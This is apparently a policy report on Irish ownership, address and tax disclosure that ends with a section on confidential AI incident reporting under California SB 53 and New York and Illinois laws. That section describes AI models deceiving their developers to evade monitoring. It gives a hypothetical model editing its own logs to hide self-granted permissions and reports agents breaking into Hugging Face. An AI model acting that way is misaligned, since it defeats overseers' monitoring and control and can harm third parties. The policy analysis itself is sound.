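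The authorities must also tell the RBO when an entry conflicts with what they know, unless doing so would interfere unnecessarily with their work. They sent no such notices in 2024 or 2025, while designated persons sent 2,592 in 2025 alone. The authorities may have better sources than the RBO, or may prefer not to reveal an investigation. Businesses checking their own customers did most of the searches and reported nearly all of the discrepancies. A bank making these checks has no particular reason to notice that a customer's owner is also a government minister.

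Some ownership information is also missing from the register itself. By the end of 2025, about 89% of companies had filed, and more than 35,000 had not. A company that cannot identify any beneficial owner enters its senior managers instead, and about one in seven entries lists managers for this reason. For example, five people who each own a fifth of a company would normally all fall below the 25% ownership threshold. In October 2026, the Oireachtas Joint Committee on Finance's *Report on Dark Money flowing through the Irish financial sector* (2026) recommended lowering the threshold.

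Since the closure, anyone can still look up a company and see how many beneficial owners it has filed, so an outsider can tell whether the RBO is withholding names or the company has filed none. Anyone who finds a company with none can report it to the RBO, which received 515 such reports in 2025. The RBO brought 31 prosecutions for failing to file that year, and it planned to start referring companies to the CRO in 2026 so that the CRO could strike them off.

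### The 2026 Regulations

A new EU directive replaced the national tests with a common one. Under that test, journalists, civil society organisations and academics are presumed to have a legitimate interest if their work concerns money laundering or related crimes. Once approved, they can search a whole register instead of asking about one company at a time.

Ireland adopted these rules in regulations summarised in *Ireland launches first national AML strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. Successful applicants receive a certificate valid for up to three years. The registrar must answer applications within a fixed time, and rejected applicants can appeal. These procedures took effect on 10 November 2026, four months after the EU's deadline. Many countries were slower. Abbott Pugh's *Two months on* (2026) lists 18 countries that the European Commission formally warned in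 September because they had not declared the access rules fully in place, and Ireland was not one of them.

Under the new rules, a journalist no longer has to link a company to a conviction. The RBO suggests sending a press card, samples of published work and a description of the investigation. Other applicants, such as a business about to sign a contract with a company, must generally name the company and prove their connection with it. Each report costs €2.50. Some approved applicants can also see past owners, which a reporter needs if an owner sold their stake just before a scandal, but no country had supplied this information in the 2025 experiment.

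The new system is still tied to financial crime. All applicants must explain how their purpose relates to preventing money laundering or terrorist financing, and the RBO warns that it is likely to refuse requests based on curiosity or marketing. A supplier who fears that a customer's owners are money launderers therefore has a case, but a supplier who only wants to know whether they often leave bills unpaid, or an employee who wonders who owns the firm, probably does not.

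It is too early to say whether the regulations work. The directive allows registers 12 working days to answer an application, so the first decisions were not due until late November, and the RBO had published no results by early December. The RBO also has not fully updated its guidance. On the same page, it invites journalists to apply and states that only designated persons can view owners' details. A useful figure in the next annual report will be the number of applications the RBO approved, which was zero in 2025.

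### Directors' home addresses

Irish law still requires company directors and secretaries to give their usual residential address to the Companies Registration Office (CRO), where anyone can obtain it for a fee. The Company Law Review Group's *Report on the Review of the provisions pertaining to the disclosure* (2025), from the body that advises the government on company law, explains that the address lets creditors and officials contact directors and distinguish between directors with the same name.

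Since 2015, a director in danger has been able to apply for an exemption that replaces their home address on the register with the company's registered office. The application needs a supporting statement from a police officer ranked chief superintendent or higher. The CRO has received about 2,000 applications, but directors must apply separately for each company, so the number of applicants may be much smaller.

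The exemption protects directors badly. It does not cover documents already on file, so a stranger can often find a director's address in last year's return. The Law Society of Ireland told the Group that unless addresses are removed from old filings, the protection is "meaningless" for anyone except a new director. The Society also understands that the police can ask for examples of threats the director has already received. By the time a director has such examples, the person making the threats may well have the address.

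The exemption also leaves officials less informed, because once the CRO grants it, the registrar has no record of where the director lives unless someone includes the address in a filing by mistake. So the registrar may not know a director's address even when old filings still show it to the public.

Even Alexander Chance of Transparency International Ireland supported a change. Chance wanted directors to remain identifiable, but warned that publishing more than necessary could lead the courts to overreact, as some commentators think they did in Sovim. Chance favoured the British system, in which directors give the registry a home address and a contact address, but only the contact address is public. Chance also pointed out that larger companies can more easily afford to pursue an exemption, although a small haulage firm might be just as exposed to intimidation by organised criminals.

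The Data Protection Commission, which enforces the GDPR in Ireland, told the Group that it had no current view on changing the law. But Irish law required the addresses before the GDPR existed, and the Commission's officials asked whether publishing them was still necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. They doubted that the police-statement exemption was an adequate safeguard, because it leaves directors to protect themselves. They also mentioned a state-owned body that had published the home addresses of private owners in the sector it regulates. After a consultation, and without formal action by the Commission, that body now publishes only the county.

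In September 2025 the Group recommended a system close to the British one. Directors would file a home address and a contact address in Ireland, and only the contact address would be public. Authorities and others who need the home address for law enforcement, regulation or court proceedings could still obtain it. Directors who already have an exemption would have to give the registrar their home address, and refusing would be an offence. These changes require legislation.

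The Group decided against removing addresses from old filings. The CRO said that removing them would mean checking potentially millions of documents, and bulk buyers of its data already hold copies and publish them on other websites. One reason the EU judges had given for restricting access was that readers can keep and spread what a register publishes. An authority cannot recall what it has published, so withholding too much at first is easier to correct than publishing too much.

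### Hiding an address and hiding an owner

Both changes limit what the public can learn about people in business, but to very different degrees. If the Group's proposals become law, the public will still be able to find out that Sam Smith is a director of a company and write to Smith there, and the police will be able to find Smith's home address. When the RBO closed to the public, people lost access to the record linking owners to their companies. If Smith owned a company through a foreign one, a member of the public might have had no lawful way to find out.

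Under the EU court's reasoning, withholding directors' home addresses is also easier to justify than restricting access to owners' names. A creditor who can reach a director at a contact address gains little from also knowing the home address, and other members of the household have not chosen a public role. But the ownership register exists to record who the owners are, so withholding their names from everyone outside a few professions needs a much stronger justification. Ireland applied the restriction to all adult owners without asking whether any of them was at risk.

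Under the address proposals, two directors named Sam Smith could both give an accountant's office in Dublin as their contact address, and a journalist could no longer use the address to tell them apart. The CRO could still distinguish them, because since June 2023 directors have had to give it a personal public service number, Ireland's equivalent of a social security number, or a substitute issued by the CRO. Neither number is public. The Group made its main recommendation on the condition that the public and creditors could still identify directors, but it did not say how. The CRO could give each director a separate public reference number, which would show that the same Sam Smith runs four companies without showing where Smith lives.

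## What Irish non-disclosure hid, and what later rules brought out

Corporation tax is a good test of whether gaps in Irish disclosure hid anything that mattered to the rest of the country. Excluding arrears from an EU court case, it brought in €32.9 billion in 2025, almost a third of all Irish tax revenue. People knew that a few multinationals paid most of it, but they largely had to guess which ones and how much. In 2026 new American and European rules made many of these companies publish figures, so people can now check their guesses.

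### What outsiders could work out

The Taxes Consolidation Act 1997 forbids the Revenue Commissioners from discussing any taxpayer's affairs, including their own dealings with that taxpayer. They publish totals instead. Revenue's *Corporation Tax* (2026) reports that the ten largest corporate groups paid 59% of receipts in 2025, without naming them.

This taxpayer secrecy binds officials but not companies, so a company may publish its own tax bill. One that files full accounts normally does, because the accounts include a tax charge. The secrecy therefore matters most when a company's accounts are missing or combine its Irish business with operations elsewhere.

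For years, economists and reporters worked out which companies paid most of Ireland's corporate tax from whatever accounts they could find. The Irish Times' *The 10 blockbuster companies behind Ireland’s corporate tax windfall* (2024) used company filings and industry sources to list the ten largest payers, but warned that the list was not definitive. The Fiscal Council (2026), Ireland's independent budget watchdog, estimated that the top three groups' share of receipts rose from 32% in 2017 to 46% in 2024. Its chart labels them as two "tech groups" and a "pharma group". The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) names them. The Fiscal Council says its estimates are "much cruder than we would like" because the public cannot get information about individual subsidiaries.

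Concentration on this scale affects people who have no dealings with the three companies. If one of them lost a patent or moved its profits abroad, the Irish state could lose billions of euro that it now spends on public services. The Fiscal Council calculates that the government plans to save only about an eighth of its corporation tax between 2026 and 2030. Voters can judge that plan better if they know which companies the money depends on.

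### What the American rule revealed

The change came from an American accounting standard, ASU 2023-09. Groups listed in the United States must now name each country that received at least 5% of the income tax they paid, and state how much cash they paid there after refunds. The first annual reports under the rule appeared in early 2026. The Irish Times collected most of the Irish figures below.

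| Company | Tax paid to Ireland in its latest reported year |
|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | $6.6 billion |
| Pfizer | $1.02 billion |
| Regeneron | $645 million |
| Johnson & Johnson | $600 million |
| Meta | $567 million |
| AbbVie | $431 million |
| Analog Devices | $371 million |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | $179 million |
| Salesforce | $92 million |

Eli Lilly, which makes the weight-loss drugs Zepbound and Mounjaro, paid Ireland twice as much tax as it paid the US federal government. Its Irish tax payments rose by $4.2 billion in one year. Pfizer, whose Irish results had not been shown separately in Dutch accounts, turned out to pay Ireland about 22% of its worldwide tax.

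Democracy Challenged's *Who pays Irish corporate tax?* (2026), from a research project at University College Dublin, covers 100 of the largest American technology, drug and medical device groups. The 35 that named Ireland paid it a total of $22.5 billion (about €19.9 billion), and Eli Lilly, Microsoft and Apple paid 80% of that.

Those three payments come to about 48% of what Ireland collected in 2025, so the Fiscal Council's estimate of 46% for 2024 was a good one. The comparison is only approximate, because Microsoft's latest financial year ended in June 2026 and Apple's in September 2026. Even so, economists willing to search company filings could work out the overall concentration, but secrecy had hidden most of the individual amounts and therefore the state's dependence on particular industries.

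The drug industry is the clearest case. In research published in March 2026 and commissioned by the industry's trade association, the stockbroker Goodbody put drug companies' share of corporation tax in 2023 at 18%. After the American filings, Goodbody's chief economist, Dermot O'Leary, estimated that their share was over a quarter in 2025.

The two estimates are for different years, so the difference between them may not reflect a mistake in the earlier one. Eli Lilly's extra $4.2 billion was worth roughly €3.6 billion, or about 11% of Ireland's 2025 receipts, and that increase alone could account for the whole difference. Economists probably learned from the American rule about a recent change, more than about an error in the earlier figure. It still matters that they learned this from an American rule, because Irish official statistics are a poor guide to industries. As the Fiscal Council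 points out, they often class a company as financial when the group that owns it mainly makes goods or sells technology.

The new figures are also incomplete and can mislead. Alphabet, Google's parent company, named only Brazil, so its Irish payments must have been below the 5% threshold. But 5% of Alphabet's tax is about $1.1 billion, so it could have paid Ireland more than Pfizer did without having to disclose it.

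Cash tax payments can also mislead, since they need not relate to the same year's profits. According to The Irish Times' *Apple’s Irish operation accounted for two-fifths of $43bn global tax payments* (2026), Apple paid $17.1 billion in Ireland for 2025 on profits there of $34 billion. That is about half of those profits, although the tax rate for large companies in Ireland is 15%. The total probably includes back taxes that Apple owed after losing a case in the EU's Court of Justice in 2024.

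The payments also do not show why the profits are in Ireland. Aidan Regan, who leads Democracy Challenged, treats them as evidence of profit shifting and notes that Eli Lilly sells almost nothing in Ireland. In its annual report, Eli Lilly attributes the increase to higher production and a payment for an earlier year, and the company has large factories in Limerick and Cork. Both explanations could be partly true. Readers would need to know how much the Irish factories earn and how much comes from rights to the drugs, but the American rule does not require companies to publish either figure.

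### Which secrecy hid what

Several arrangements hid the figures, and different rules ended them. Companies that did not file accounts were only part of the cause.

| What hid the figures | Example | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from filing accounts | The largest taxpayers' accounts before 2017 | The 2017 Act closed most of the exemption |
| Taxpayer secrecy | Each company's payments to Revenue | The secrecy remains, but many companies must now publish the figures themselves |
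| Accounts merged with a foreign parent's | Pfizer's Irish business | The American rule made Pfizer publish its Irish tax |
| A business split among many Irish companies | Accenture's 23 Irish entities | An EU rule requires one combined figure for each member state |

The best evidence about the accounts exemption is when the largest taxpayers' accounts became available. Brian Cronin, the economist behind the Fiscal Council's estimates, has tracked these companies since 2017, and The Currency's *Eli Lilly’s Irish tax bill almost tripled* explains that no accounts were available for them before then. The timing matches the 2017 Act, so the old exemption is the likely reason. If so, it hid the accounts of companies that were paying about a third of Ireland's corporation tax.

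Since then, the exemption has explained much less of what stays hidden. Apple's main Irish company files accounts with the CRO, and its accounts for the year to September 2025 recorded $12.1 billion of corporation tax. That figure was public before Apple's parent company had to report under the American rule. Merged accounts and taxpayer secrecy kept Pfizer's figures hidden, so abolishing every remaining unlimited company would not have revealed them.

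The Irish Times' *EU rules shed light on scale of Accenture, News Corp* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Accenture has accumulated earnings of $93.4 billion in Ireland, more than Apple and Microsoft combined. Accumulated earnings are profits a company has kept over the years rather than paid out, so the figure doesn't mean Accenture earns more in Ireland than Apple does. Before the EU rule, finding this total would have meant collecting the accounts of 23 companies and removing the amounts they owed or paid each other.

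Data protection law played no part in any of these cases.

### The deferral clause, step by step

Ireland's version of the EU rule on public country-by-country reporting is in the Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Disclosure of Income Tax Information by Certain Undertakings and Branches)* (2023), S.I. 322 of 2023. It applies to groups with revenue above €750 million in two consecutive years. These groups must publish their revenue, profit, tax, accumulated earnings and number of employees for each EU country and each country on the EU's list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions, with some exceptions for recent additions to the list. They may combine their figures for the rest of the world.

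The regulations also contain a deferral clause, which lets a company withhold a figure for a limited time. It works as follows.

1. **Serious prejudice.** The company must believe that publishing a specific item would "seriously prejudice" its competitive position. The test is the company's own opinion.
2. **A visible omission.** The report must state that the company has left something out.
3. **Reasons.** The report must also explain why publication would do serious harm.
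4. **Five years.** The company must publish the missing item in a later report within five years.
5. **Excluded countries.** The company cannot withhold figures for any country on the EU's list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions.

A group that leaves its Irish profit out of a report published in December 2026 would therefore have to reveal it by December 2031. It could use the clause again every year, so the public would always be reading five-year-old figures. Shrinking companies also have a loophole. If a group does not have to report during the five years, it can wait until its next report, and a group that stays below the €750 million threshold may never have to produce one.

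When The Currency counted the first Irish filings, 22 groups operating in Ireland had published reports and only one had used the clause to withhold anything. W&R Barnett, a Belfast company that trades in agricultural commodities, left out its profit and tax in the Republic of Ireland.

It is too early to conclude that companies will rarely use the clause. The Companies Registration Office's *Document library* shows that more reports arrived in September and October. According to *Public CbCR in Ireland* (2026), a guide by the advisory firm RBK, groups whose financial year is the calendar year have until 31 December 2026 to file. The large American groups also have less reason than others to defer disclosure, since many must publish their Irish tax in the United States anyway.

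### What happened in Romania

Romania was the first country to apply the EU rule, so it has more experience with the clause. Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta (2026), in *Comply, Refuse, or Defer*, read all 164 reports they could find from the first two years. Companies used the clause in 21 of them, about 13%.

Some companies gave specific reasons for withholding figures. Colgate-Palmolive withheld its revenue, but not its tax, because many of its competitors in Romania were private companies or had no business there, and so did not have to publish. International Distribution Services, a British logistics group, gave a much broader reason, that rivals could copy its strategies or adjust their prices, and withheld every figure for every country. Several companies complained that Romania had applied the rule before everyone else. In 11 of the 21 reports, the company promised full disclosure once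 the rule applied across the EU, as it now does.

Foreign parents' refusal to supply information left more reports incomplete than the deferral clause did. In 35 cases the Romanian subsidiary reported only its local business because its parent, such as Apple, Nestlé or Pfizer, had refused to supply the rest. Irish law also allows this. If a parent outside the EU does not provide the information, the Irish subsidiary must publish what it has and state that the parent did not supply everything. The parent does not have to give a reason, and nobody has to publish the missing figures five years later, as the deferral clause would require. An American group that wants to keep its figures secret is therefore better off refusing its subsidiary's request than using the clause.

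Readers also could not always tell whether a company had withheld anything. The standard form has a section for omitted information, but a company with nothing to declare can leave the section out, and 75 reports did not include it. Aliprandi and colleagues judged 48 of these to be otherwise complete, but in the other 27 they could not tell whether the company had lawfully combined figures or withheld them without saying so. They recommend making every company state either what it has left out or that it has left out nothing. The statement would take one sentence, and a company that wanted to hide an omission would have to lie in a published document.

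Aliprandi and colleagues estimate that only 20% of the 569 non-EU groups covered by the rule in Romania published a report. Romania has no specific penalty for failing to publish, whereas Ireland does. Ireland also requires auditors to state in the following year's accounts whether the company had to publish a report and whether it did, which should make missing reports easier to find.

### The deferral clause and the unlimited company

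The five questions from the start of the report show how the deferral clause differs from the exemption for unlimited companies whose owners really are liable for their debts.

| Question | Deferral clause | Exempt unlimited company |
|---|---|---|
| Is the existence of the withheld matter visible? | Yes, if the company obeys the rule | Yes, because its annual return has no accounts attached |
| Does the company give a reason? | Yes, in the report | No, its legal form is enough |
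| Does someone able to act read it? | Yes, tax authorities receive similar figures in confidence | Partly; Revenue deals with it as a taxpayer, but the CRO does not receive its accounts |
| Does anyone check the reason? | Not routinely | Not routinely |
| Does the secrecy end? | Normally within five years | Not while the company qualifies |

The deferral clause is better on reasons and time limits, but it still falls short of legitimate confidentiality because nobody has to check whether the company's reason is true. The auditors confirm only that a report exists. Tax authorities see the figures but use them to assess tax, not to judge whether a competitor could exploit them.

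The Corporate Enforcement Authority, which enforces company law, can investigate and prosecute. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €5,000, and individuals can go to prison for up to six months. But a prosecutor who doubted a company's reason would presumably have to prove that the company did not believe it, which is much harder than proving that the reason was bad.

Companies' advisers supported this arrangement. In *Public Consultation on the transposition of Directive (EU) 2021/2101*, Bromell argued on behalf of the accountancy firm KPMG that directors know best which figures are sensitive, and pointed out that EU law does not require an independent arbiter. Directors do know most about their own business, but they also have the most to gain from exaggerating the danger of disclosure. Their knowledge therefore justifies asking them for evidence, but not letting them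 decide alone.

The European Commission must review the rule by June 2027. Aliprandi and colleagues suggest that it consider requiring a regulator's approval for each deferral, defining serious prejudice more strictly or shortening the five-year deferral period. The Commission will have to decide before companies must publish even the earliest deferred figures, so it can read the companies' reasons for deferral but can't check them against those figures.

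### Why a total can give a company away

Revenue publishes totals without names, a compromise between secrecy and openness that works only if no single company makes up too much of the total.

Suppose three drug companies pay €100 million in tax between them. Company A pays €90 million, B pays €8 million and C pays €2 million. A statistics office publishes only the total. B subtracts its own €8 million and learns that A and C together paid €92 million. If B knows that C is tiny, it can estimate A's bill at just under €92 million, which is about 2% too high.

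Statisticians guard against this with a dominance rule. They withhold a total if its largest contributors make up more than a set share of it. If the limit were 85% for the largest two, the office would withhold this total, because A and B paid 98% of it. If ten companies had paid €10 million each, the largest two would have paid 20%, and the office could publish the total.

Withholding one number is often not enough. If the office reports that all manufacturers paid €400 million, and that manufacturers other than drug companies paid €300 million, anyone can find the missing €100 million by subtraction. The office then has to withhold a second figure, or combine the drug companies' figure with another industry's.

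The same arithmetic applies to Ireland's largest taxpayers. The Fiscal Council estimates that two companies paid about €11 billion in 2024. If Revenue published a total for those two, each could subtract its own payment to find the other's. In a total for the top three, about €13 billion, the two companies' share would be borderline under an 85% limit. They would have paid about two thirds of the €16.7 billion that Revenue published as the total for the ten largest groups in 2024, which is well within the limit. Totals of AI incidents from a handful of developers would have the same problem.

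Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) faced the problem on a larger scale in July 2016, when it reported that gross domestic product (GDP) had grown by 26.3% in 2015. Much of the growth came from multinationals moving assets to Ireland. The CSO could not name these companies to explain the figure, because the Statistics Act 1993 forbids it from publishing information that identifies a company. Outside economists later attributed much of the jump to Apple.

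The CSO responded by publishing modified gross national income, which removes some of the distortions that multinationals cause, such as the depreciation of intellectual property they have moved to Ireland. It also now publishes combined figures for the industries that foreign multinationals dominate, and separate figures for the rest of the economy. These measures work well for someone who wants to know how fast the Irish economy is growing, since that person does not need Apple's figures. They are less useful to someone who wants to know what would happen to the Irish budget if a rival produced a better weight-loss drug, because that person needs a company's name.

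### What disclosure costs

Naming the companies has harmed Ireland, or at least worried people in government. An anonymous senior source in Dublin who is familiar with tax policy told The Irish Times that the American figures put the country "in the crosshairs" of President Trump, who might object to American companies paying so much tax abroad. The worry is reasonable, but American lawmakers also have a legitimate interest in those payments, and Ireland already depended on the payments before anyone published the amounts.

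Harm to the companies themselves is a more serious objection. Bromell argued that a group that publishes its profits country by country gives information to competitors that publish nothing because they are based elsewhere or operate in only one country. This would hurt most in a small specialised market, where customers and suppliers could use a company's margins against it in negotiations. Bromell also raised the privacy and safety of families who own businesses. Another example was an Irish company with sales of €760 million at home and only €3 million abroad, which would have to report as though it were a large multinational. These are predictions from an adviser to the companies concerned, but academic research supports some of them.

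Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size Management by European Private Firms to Minimize Proprietary Costs of Disclosure*, studied private companies near the size limits above which European law makes them publish more. They found more companies just below the limits than expected if companies ignored them, which suggests that some were keeping their reported size down. Some may have done so to save on auditors' fees, because the same limits often determine whether a company needs an audit. Still, a company that limits its size to avoid a rule must expect the rule to be expensive.

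Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) went further in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* and asked whether publication changes what companies do. They compared European countries and industries, because size limits subject a larger share of companies to full reporting in some than in others. They also studied a reform in Germany, where many limited companies had ignored their duty to publish accounts until the state began enforcing it effectively in 2007. Both comparisons indicated that forced publication discourages innovation. A company that develops a profitable product has less to gain if competitors can see the profit in its accounts.

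Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke found that what competitors learned from each other's published accounts did not make up for the fall in the number of companies innovating, and that innovation became more concentrated in a few large firms. This lends some support to the small Irish companies that lobbied against the 2017 Act. The government had replied that an exemption would be unfair to rivals that already published. That is still correct, but it only addresses fairness between competitors, and the research suggests that whole industries may produce fewer new ideas.

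The finding is a better argument for protecting small companies than large ones. The accounts of a company with one product show what that product earns. A multinational's figures for a whole country usually combine many products, so a competitor learns much less from them, and the €750 million threshold already keeps small companies out of country-by-country reporting. W&R Barnett may be an exception, if its business in the Republic is mostly in one trade and the Irish figures would reveal its margin. But the research measures the effect of publishing full accounts, often every year and soon after the events. It gives no reason to think that a profit figure would still be very useful to a competitor after five years, so even a company with a good case for delay has no case for permanent secrecy.

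## What AI developers must report in confidence

The Irish deferral clause normally makes a company publish a withheld figure within five years. American laws on AI incident reports set no such deadline. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has required reports since August 2025. Under all four laws, developers report to officials rather than to the public. The laws differ in which events count, how much a developer has to explain, and whether an outsider could ever obtain a report.

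### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model.

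A frontier developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, although most duties in SB 53 fall only on large developers and CalMatters (2025) described the law as targeting only them. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking a fine under it.

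### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human supervision; or evades the control of its developer or user.

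The law then defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Kind of incident | Would count | Would probably not count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury | A thief uses stolen weights in an attack that injures a nurse | A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt |
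| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | An unsupervised AI agent steals $2 billion | An unsupervised AI agent steals $20 million |
| Loss of control causes death or injury | A model that nobody can stop shuts down a ventilator and a patient dies | A model that nobody can stop deletes a hospital's billing records |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model hides dangerous activity from the staff who monitor it | A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it |

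Sidhu and colleagues point out that deception is the only one of these that a developer must report before anyone has been harmed. The developer must first decide whether the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and two companies could reasonably disagree about that.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state concluded the incident did not meet the high threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked the state for a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

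### From discovery to the state's files

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a model they use for programming has been editing its own activity logs to hide that it was giving itself extra permissions. Nobody was testing for this. The company decides that the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so it must report a critical safety incident.

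The developer has 15 days, until 16 March, to report to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. The web page of the unit that handles the reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal for submitting them. Members of the public can also use the portal.

The law requires the form to cover only four matters: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The company could describe the incident in one paragraph, without explaining the cause, estimating how long the behaviour went on or describing a remedy. Such a report can alert an official to a problem, but another developer could not use it to look for the same fault. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that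 California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

If the engineers had found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of the Office of Emergency Services. The law is unclear on whether this warning replaces the 15-day report, so a careful company would send both.

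Suppose the engineers learn in April that the model has been editing its logs since December. The company "may file an amended report", but the reporting rules don't require it to. The Office could still have a report of a brief episode that the developer knows lasted for months.

The Office must review every report from a developer, and may review reports from the public. SB 53 does not define a review or require a reply, and it does not expressly allow the Office to investigate a developer or order changes. Only the Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, can sue for a fine. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the policy report that influenced SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they receive.

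The Office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't require them to share the reports, though CalMatters expected legislators and the Governor to receive them. If the Office doesn't share a report, its own staff may be the only people outside the company who read it.

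### What Californians can find out

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets Californians request state documents. Because the state constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access, they added a finding that these reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or hamper the response to an incident.

This is a good reason to withhold some reports, or parts of them, but the exemption is much broader than that reason justifies. It covers reports that contain nothing dangerous, and it has no end date, so it still applies after the developer has fixed the fault. No official has to decide whether publishing a particular report would do harm. The exemption does not expressly forbid the Office from choosing to release a report, but an official has little to gain by doing so.

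The public should instead learn about incidents from an annual report. The Office must produce the first on 1 January 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The log-editing incident in the example above would appear, without the company's name, in the report due in January 2028, ten months after the engineers discovered it.

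The law requires the annual report to be sent to the Legislature and the Governor but does not mention publication. However, the state keeps a public list of such documents. The entry for this report, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link each year and no end date.

Even a short annual report would be useful, because outsiders cannot currently tell whether developers have reported ten incidents or none. A total of zero after a year of well-known AI incidents would show that the definition excludes most of what people worry about, or that companies are not reporting. But the Office will have trouble publishing much more than a total, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of an incident may be enough to identify the company. For the same reason, Ireland's tax authority cannot safely publish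 a figure for its two largest taxpayers.

### Risks from models used inside the company

SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the Office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Internal use means a developer's own use of its models, for example to write code or run experiments. Outsiders are least likely to notice a problem here because the model may have no customers.

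Developers must send these summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and give to the Office in writing. The law does not define "reasonable", so a company could propose sending summaries once a year and the Office would have no clear power to refuse.

These summaries are more secret than incident reports. The Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the public records exemption covers them too. The rule on passing incident reports to other parts of government does not mention the summaries. The annual report covers only incidents, so the public learns nothing from the summaries, not even how many the Office received. SB 53 does not expressly require anyone to review them.

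The narrow access is easy to defend because a summary might describe an unreleased model's abilities or a weakness in the company's security. But keeping the summaries from the public is much easier to accept when someone in government has to read them. The Office could publish a list of the developers that sent their summaries on time without revealing the contents.

### Blacked-out passages in published documents

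Large developers must also publish a safety framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and a transparency report for each new model. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter transparency report. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), which sets out these duties, lets developers redact the documents on the grounds described earlier, such as trade secrets and public safety.

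The developer has to describe and justify each redaction. For example, it might write that it removed two paragraphs about a test of biological knowledge because they would help someone make a weapon. A reader could then ask whether the test found a problem, or whether other developers had withheld similar results. If even the subject of the test were dangerous to reveal, the developer could describe the redaction more vaguely.

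The Irish deferral clause and the Californian rule on keeping the original both set a five-year period. When it ends, an Irish company normally has to publish the figure, whereas a Californian developer may destroy the original. The Californian section does not require the developer to send the original to the state in the meantime.

These redaction rules do not apply to incident reports, because developers do not publish those reports. An entire incident report can therefore stay confidential without anyone having to justify it, even though a developer must justify redacting a single sentence of its safety framework.

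### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators first passed tied incidents to harms such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to Sidhu and colleagues. On 27 March 2026, the Governor signed an amendment that replaced that version and adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. The law firm briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system.

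In New York, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to a summary of the Act by IRMI, an insurance publisher. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident.

Suppose the engineers in the earlier example found the altered logs on 1 March but took until 20 March to conclude that the incident met the definition. The company could argue that its California deadline was 4 April. In New York, the altered logs alone might support a reasonable belief, which would make the report due on 4 March. The New York rule gives a company less reason to prolong an internal investigation.

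New York's form requires the same few facts as California's, and New York also exempts the reports from its public records law. But New York's office has more freedom to use the reports. It may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it may choose whether to consider trade secrets and similar risks before doing so, whereas California officials must strongly consider them. Developers also need the office's agreement to submit summaries on any schedule other than quarterly.

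The office must also produce an annual report, starting on 1 January 2028. The report can include anything the office thinks relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could discuss what the office has learned from internal-use summaries. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulators can write rules to shape how the law works, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions. New York may therefore be able to correct a weak reporting form sooner.

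Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. It also has a 72-hour deadline, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. A prosecutor will therefore receive each report directly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists annual reports and an exemption from the state's Freedom of Information Act.

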